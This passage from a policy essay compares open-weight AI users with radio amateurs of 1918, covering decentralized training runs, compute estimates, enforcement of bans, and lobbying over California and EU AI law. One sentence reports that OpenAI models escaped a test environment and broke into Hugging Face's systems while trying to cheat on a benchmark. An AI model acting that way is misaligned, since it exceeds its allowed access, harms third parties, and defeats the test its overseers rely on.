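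INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, and only approved contributors could take part. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) thanks companies such as Hugging Face and individuals identified only by online handles, so some private people did help. Nous Research also limited its Consilience run to approved contributors, which its *Democratizing AI* describes as a first stage before a fully open network.

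The company Pluralis has come closest to training on scattered private machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how it split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and gave each machine only one. Text passed through the stages in order, with the signals between them compressed about 100-fold. Several machines worked on each stage, and every 20 steps they averaged 5 per cent of their parameters in the background, so none had to stop and wait. The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and continued even though machines left 607 times. Per unit of computing power, it processed text at 63 per cent of the rate of a data-centre run.

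But this was only partly a hobbyists' project. Pluralis supplied about 44 of the roughly 105 machines working at any one time, including all those on the first and last stages. Of the 330 machines that outsiders contributed, only 55 per cent had gaming cards, and the rest had professional cards. The median contributor's machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, whereas a gaming PC might have 32 or 64. Pluralis explains in *What is Agora?* that its runs combine home computers with machines from cloud providers and small rental firms, so many of the contributed machines were probably rented servers. A September 2025 run used more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards, according to Pluralis, but processed much less text.

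The table gives the main runs. The operation counts assume six operations per parameter per token, except for Pluralis-8B, whose total the company measured.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 data-centre chips, approved contributors only |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved contributors only |
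| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis, 2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | More than 1,700 consumer-grade cards |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Up to 20 sites a round, each with at least eight data-centre chips |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | About 105 machines at a time, with gaming and professional cards |

TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B, a newer run with 100 billion parameters, the largest ever announced. The run used 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in five American data centres. Even at full theoretical speed, those chips would need about a year to match the computing used to train Covenant-72B, so Orion-100B is probably the largest only by number of parameters.

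The resulting models are well behind the frontier. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had released almost three years earlier. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent in the same comparison, about the score expected from guessing among four choices.

### How many cards a frontier model would take

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. The training run for Pluralis-8B gives a realistic speed for a consumer card on a home-style network. It took 3.08 × 10²² operations over 40 days on about 100 cards at a time, or about 90 trillion useful operations per second per card. This is probably a little high for a typical gaming card, since many of the machines had professional cards.

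- In a day, one card does 9 × 10¹³ × 86,400, or about 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- Grok 4 would therefore take about 64 million card-days, or 176,000 years on a single card.
- To finish in 100 days, a project would need about 640,000 cards.

At the 2025 price of an RTX 5090, those cards would cost $1.6 billion. At 575 watts each, they would draw nearly 370 megawatts.

This calculation assumes that 640,000 cards could work together as efficiently as 100, and that none would drop out. If the project suffered the sixfold loss that Epoch AI projected for 10,000 sites, it would need almost 4 million cards. The calculation also leaves out the failed experiments before a successful run, data collection, and the engineers' pay. A frontier model might have to be split among many more machines than Pluralis used, with more chances for delay.

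Volunteers who kept a constant share of the world's chips would also fall further behind every year if recent growth rates held. The computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

On the other hand, good models may need less compute than Grok 4 did. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic recently disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many took considerably less. At 10²⁶ operations, the example would need about 130,000 cards. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. He used 3 × 10²⁶ as a working figure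 for Claude Fable 5, which would mean about 390,000 cards.

Volunteers have never assembled that much computing power. The largest volunteer project, Folding@home, simulates how proteins move. At its peak it was faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Epoch AI calculates that the same power applied to AI for 100 days would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of Anthropic's figure. Folding@home also had an easier task, because volunteers could work on separate pieces without constantly exchanging results.

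People might contribute more machines if they were paid. Epoch AI estimates that Bitcoin's network uses $30 billion of equipment, which people bought to earn money. The same amount spent on AI hardware would be enough for a frontier training run. But a network on that scale would consist largely of businesses, and a government could regulate them like any others.

Distributed training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that it would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubted that this would happen this decade. A later run, Covenant-72B, supports that doubt, because it used no more compute than the top of the range Epoch had already given for existing runs.

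### Depending on other people's models and chips

Before the war, an amateur could build a whole station himself, and many firms could supply the parts he did not make. His station could be useful without rivaling the Navy's, since it only needed to reach the next amateur.

People who run AI models cannot make the most important parts themselves. The best open-weight models come from a few companies. The investor Tunguz's list of releases and previews from July 2026 named the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek and the American start-up Thinking Machines. If all of them stopped publishing while the frontier kept advancing, open models would fall behind by roughly another month every month, minus whatever users could gain by adapting existing models. Without those gains, a four-month lag would grow to about 16 months in a year.

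If the US government took over American AI laboratories, hobbyists could still use new models from China, but only as long as Chinese companies saw a business reason to publish them and the Chinese government allowed it.

They depend on chip makers even more. Every training run described here whose hardware is known used Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's count of the world's AI computing power covers just three families of chips, from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and no hobbyist can make one at home. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. The American government could therefore influence who got new chips, though the cards already in people's computers would keep working for years.

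Amateurs faced a milder version of this problem after the war, when a few companies controlled the patents on vacuum tubes. But an amateur who could not get a tube could still use a crystal detector. Someone without a suitable graphics card can run small models on an ordinary processor, but cannot train a large one in a reasonable time.

### What a ban could reach

Anyone who used a transmitter in 1917 revealed its location, but a secret receiver was harder to find. A model on a home computer is harder still to find, because it needs no aerial and runs on a graphics card that might be there for video games. An inspector could stop an owner from using a radio set by sealing it, but an official who deleted one copy of a model would leave all the others working, including copies in other countries. To enforce a ban on private use, the government would have to search people's computers, which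 would be far more intrusive than looking for aerials from the street.

A government could still enforce much of a ban. Companies usually publish weights through well-known hosting sites, so it could order the companies and sites within its territory to stop. It could also find most people who run the largest models, because they rent hardware from cloud providers that keep customer records. Models small enough to run on a home computer would be the hardest to suppress, but they are less capable than the best open-weight models.

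Large-scale training is easier to control than small-scale training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that regulators focus on big data centres because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Training across many small sites weakens this kind of control, and Epoch AI thinks it means regulators can't reach models below a certain size by watching data centres.

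The distributed runs so far have been easy to see, though. Avraham and colleagues describe a central service that approved every machine joining Pluralis-8B. Pluralis recorded 612 internet addresses that tried to join and showed the spread of participating machines on a public website. A government could have ended the run with an order to the company. Covenant AI's run had no list of approved participants, but the participants exchanged updates through storage provided by Cloudflare, a large American company.

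The falling cost of frontier models could make training harder to police. backslashN worried that if 10²⁶ operations are enough, international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters will miss dangerous projects. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. The problem is serious, but mainly because of smaller companies and foreign governments, since a hobbyist group would still have to find 130,000 graphics cards.

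Any ban would also depend on people choosing to obey it, as most amateurs did in 1917. Companies and universities would probably obey a ban on open weights because they have a lot to lose. Individuals might too, if they believed the danger was real and the ban was temporary.

A temporary ban would hurt AI hobbyists more than it hurt the radio amateurs. The amateurs could not transmit for thirty months, but when they returned in October 1919, their old spark sets could still reach other stations. Someone who stopped getting new AI models for thirty months in the summer of 2023 would still have been using LLaMA-2 at the start of 2026, after better models had been released.

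## Have open-model developers and users been able to change AI law?

Supporters of open-weight models have won several fights over AI law since 2023. Officials and legislators in California, Washington and Brussels considered rules that would have made such models harder to publish, but in each place they settled on something milder. Hobbyists benefited, but companies and investors did most of the lobbying, in their own interests.

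### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers test the largest models for catastrophic risks. As amended, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

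Open-source developers objected to the bill's shutdown rule because nobody can shut down a copy of a model on a stranger's computer. Wiener limited the rule to copies under the developer's control. He also added a clause saying that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning somebody else's model would not count as its developer. In August he dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened.

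By then the bill posed no direct threat to hobbyists. It would not have covered even Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1, which had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Its opponents still included Meta, Google, OpenAI, the start-up investor Y Combinator, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers.

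These opponents were thinking about the next generation of models. Hobbyists had reason to care about that too, since they relied on Meta to publish them. But the amendments, like Captain Todd's in 1918, gave hobbyists most of what they needed and left the companies with strong reason to keep fighting.

Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it judged models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. The veto pleased the open-model side, but Newsom's reasoning could hurt them later, because there is little point in exempting small models if they are as dangerous as large ones.

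Exactly a year later, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Governor Newsom's office, 2025) announced a successor, SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom had accepted a size limit after all. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill and that it lost safety and liability provisions before it passed. California has since gone further with state standards for outside auditors of AI, which the governor's office called the first in the country (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

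### The federal inquiry of 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI warned that publishing a model's weights could bring "substantial security risks", because users could remove its safeguards. It told the Commerce Department to study the question. The work went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which also manages the federal government's use of the radio spectrum. After reading more than 300 public comments, the agency concluded in July 2024 that the government should monitor open models but not restrict them.

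NTIA based this on "marginal risk", the danger that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. If a criminal can get the same help from a closed chatbot, the open model's marginal risk is only what comes from losing the company's monitoring and safeguards. Ramaswamy and Perault write in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026) that the evidence NTIA received made many of the feared harms look speculative. Both work for a16z, which invests in companies that use open models, so they are not neutral. NTIA's finding depended on what models could do in 2024. Open models can now build working attacks on web browsers, so a new inquiry might reach a different conclusion.

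The government has nevertheless become friendlier to open weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department left them out of a new export rule for AI, and the Trump administration scrapped the rule that spring. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a section on encouraging open models. Ramaswamy and Perault think lawmakers changed their minds when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model and they saw that the United States might fall behind, which would mean that Chinese competition helped American open models more than American lobbying did.

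### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts some users and open-model developers from certain duties. People who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes have no duties under the Act as users. Developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They lose this exemption if they charge for the model or if it poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

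This leaves hobbyists plenty of room. Covenant-72B, trained over the internet, used about a twentieth of the limit. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also protect most people who adapt models, because someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. But the limit catches some developers whose models hobbyists use. Llama 3.1 had used almost four times the limit by the time the Act came into force. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

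Volunteers had a more visible part here than in California. In 2023 GitHub and Hugging Face, two companies that host open-source projects, published proposals for the Act with several non-profits. Two of the non-profits, EleutherAI and LAION, had started as online volunteer groups. Later that year the French start-up Mistral lobbied for lighter rules on general-purpose models. It had the French government's support, which probably influenced the outcome more than the proposals did.

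### The letters of July 2026

The biggest campaign so far concerned Chinese models. In mid-July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the United States had no detailed standards yet. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, feared that rules presented as safety measures would protect the largest companies from competition.

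Reports then emerged that the administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Four days later, on 24 July, a group of 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. They did not mention China. In Nvidia's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argued that open models make AI cheaper, keep customers from depending on a single supplier and help defenders against cyberattacks. They conceded that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They opposed early restrictions and asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

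They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. American officials had accused Chinese companies of using it to copy American models.

The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and a16z. Amazon, Google and OpenAI joined later, and Microsoft's page for the letter (2026) lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August, all of them organisations. Some are close to hobbyists, such as EleutherAI, Nous Research, the programmers' group GPU MODE, and Ollama, whose software runs models on home computers. But the letter refers only to start-ups, businesses, universities and public institutions, not to people who use models out of personal interest.

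Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or hackers, because such threats are unlikely to come from legitimate businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

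Amodei disputed the letter's claim that open models help defenders. In biology, he argued, a model might soon help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even in a good case. This seems right, and the signatories had no answer to it. Their argument about computer security is stronger. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so the company ran open models on its own machines.

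On 28 July, a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* took a different position. Its 1,324 signatories, who worked for frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the two letters are more compatible than they seem. AI would spread through the whole economy, while a few companies kept control of frontier AI and helped write the rules for it. Hobbyists could accept that, much as the League could accept Navy ownership of commercial radio.

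The open-weights campaign got what it wanted, at least for a while. By mid-October the government had imposed no ban and, Zhou found, had not put Chinese developers on a trade blacklist over distillation. But the letter may not be the reason, because in June, a month before it appeared, the administration had already declined to blacklist DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, although an interagency panel had approved the move. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, says the administration held off because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou adds that Anthropic introduced its own defences against distillation in October, and that Sacks thought such defences made government action less urgent.

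The dispute continues. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let the federal government stop a model's release and would override state AI laws. On 2 December, a trade group for software companies was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

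### Companies that speak for hobbyists

American Marconi's staff ran the National Amateur Wireless Association, so amateurs who protested through it in 1918 were also helping the company. The closest modern equivalent is the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 with dozens of universities, start-ups and other organisations. When it opposed New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier models, the Alliance called itself "representatives of the open source AI community" and objected that the bill would make developers liable for uses they could not control. Investors make similar claims. In a 2024 op-ed, a16z said heavy regulation would burden start-ups "along with the researchers, academics and hobbyists" who work on open source.

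These claims are often fair, because hobbyists, like companies, need somebody to publish models. A dispute in California in 2026 showed where their interests can differ. The state's AI Transparency Act requires developers to build hidden labels into AI-generated content. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a developer who learned that a licensee had removed the labelling feature would have to revoke the licence. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs asked legislators to change this through a new bill, SB 1000. They pointed out that open-source licences are permanent, and that programmers build on each other's work because nobody can withdraw it.

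The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), a charity that supports open-source software, disagreed. It wrote a template letter for individuals to send to their state senators, signed "J. Hobbyist", with blanks for the sender's details. The letter accuses the companies of "purposely misunderstanding" open-source licences to fight a law they dislike, and adds that none of them releases a complete generative AI system under such a licence. Its legal argument is weaker, because one of its main points defends clauses that the companies had not attacked. Still, the letter is this dispute's closest equivalent to the League's blue cards, and it was aimed at companies claiming to speak for open source.

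Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law rewrote licensees' duties and removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public in California can use. For a hobbyist who puts a small model online, the removal of the threshold may matter more than the licensing clause the companies campaigned about.

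### How open-model users compare with the amateurs of 1918

The ARRL could write to every licensed amateur because the government kept a list of them. Nobody has a similar list of people who run open models, since they need no licence. Ramaswamy and Perault report that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026, but this doesn't show how many people use them, because a single company's servers can download the same model thousands of times. Hugging Face and GitHub could email many of these users, but would do so only if they agreed with the cause. Gernsback's mailing of 1918 similarly went to a business's customers.

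Open models also have no obvious counterpart to Hiram Percy Maxim. He did not make his living from radio, so congressmen could believe that he spoke for amateurs. The best-known advocate of open models in July was Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells more chips whenever more people run models. Independent voices include Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser who told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". But he does not lead an association of users who could back him with letters.

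The amateurs' best argument was that the Navy needed trained operators. Governments have no such need for AI hobbyists, but American officials want open models that can compete with China's. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, would direct the Commerce Department to promote such models (Rep. Gabe Evans's office, 2026, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*). The bill would help American developers, but it might do little for most people who build on open models, since Ramaswamy and Perault put the share using Chinese ones at 80 per cent.

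Amateurs can also help by discovering what a technology is good for. David Lang, co-founder of an underwater robot company, is one of the few writers to compare radio amateurs directly with AI users. In *Watch the Amateurs*, he recalls that companies saw radio as a wireless telegraph until people began playing records over the air. He thinks Google and Microsoft made a similar mistake by treating language models mainly as search engines while ordinary users were producing strange pictures and poems. Such discoveries are a good reason to let people experiment, but they give amateurs little political protection. Frank Conrad, the central figure in Lang's story, was an engineer at Westinghouse, and the government barred amateurs from broadcasting entertainment soon after such broadcasts became popular.

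Open-model users have stronger commercial allies than the amateurs had. American Marconi was one company, under suspicion for its British ownership, whereas most of the American technology industry supported the July letter. One signatory, 1789 Capital, is an investment firm that Donald Trump Jr. joined in 2024.

Such allies give their support only while it serves their own interests. In Make:'s *Unleash The Amateurs*, Lang writes that Marconi's company opposed early radio bills because it hoped interference from amateurs would push the Navy to buy better equipment. Microsoft's record is similar. Its former chief executive once called the open-source system Linux "a cancer", as a16z recalls, yet in 2026 the company organised a letter that opens by praising open-source pioneers. OpenAI signed that letter within days of warning Washington about open models.

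It also helped the amateurs in 1918 that the Navy needed a vote in Congress to get a permanent monopoly. Presidents now have more power to act alone. The Commerce Department can ban foreign technology on security grounds, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, and it could try the same with Chinese models. A licensing system for American models would probably need a new law, which would give users time to organise, but they could still fail. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the campaign against it, and only the governor's veto stopped the bill.

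In the 1990s, users of encryption software did well against a government that could act without a vote. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his encryption code, and in 1999 an appeals court held that such code was protected speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Software companies had been lobbying for the same change because they were losing foreign sales. Encryption software is a closer precedent for open models than radio is, since both are files that anyone can copy. But hobbyists cannot train a frontier model the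 way one person could write PGP, so a government may be able to stop the next large model from appearing even though it could not stop encryption from spreading.

### An exemption for small or older models

The amateur exemption of 1918 would have been a small concession for the Navy. The modern equivalent would be an exemption for models that are too small or too old to be especially dangerous. This is probably the most likely settlement, because legislators already write laws this way. SB 53 and the European Act both exempt smaller models from their strictest duties, and Amodei supports fully exempting less capable models made by start-ups and universities. The main evidence against it is SB 1000, which removed an exemption for small developers. But SB 1000 deals with labelling AI-generated pictures rather than preventing catastrophes, and a small system can make a convincing fake.

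Size is an imperfect guide to danger, though. Zhou reports that Reflection AI's open model Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them at a time. At six operations per active parameter per token, its developer could train it on about 70 trillion tokens before reaching the European limit of 10²⁵ operations, roughly twice as much text as Alibaba reported using for Qwen3 in 2025. So a developer could build a very capable model without reaching the limit, and as training methods improve, the same computing power will produce more capable models.

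Critics of open weights think any generous exemption would be far riskier than an amateur waveband. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared publishing the weights of big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, a chain that began in 1921 by supplying radio amateurs. The comparison is exaggerated for most of today's open models, but a mistaken exemption would be much harder to undo than a badly chosen wavelength limit.

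Safety tests would deal with this better than a size limit, because they measure what a model can do. They would have to happen before publication and allow for fine-tuning, which users can use to remove safeguards that worked during the test. Large companies could easily pay for such tests, but a volunteer group might not be able to, so an automatic exemption for clearly weak models would still make sense.

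Another option is to delay the release of open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that leading laboratories publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, once these pass independent risk tests. In return, the laboratories could cooperate on security without breaking competition law. Hobbyists would have a steady supply of American models, which they now lack.

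A delay would also give defenders time to prepare, but how much it helps depends on the threat. A year is long enough to fix many of the software flaws that a new model can find. It may be much too short to prepare for biological threats if Amodei is right about how long vaccines take. After a year, a model's hacking ability might no longer be a reason to withhold it, but the information it could provide about viruses might still make it too dangerous to publish.
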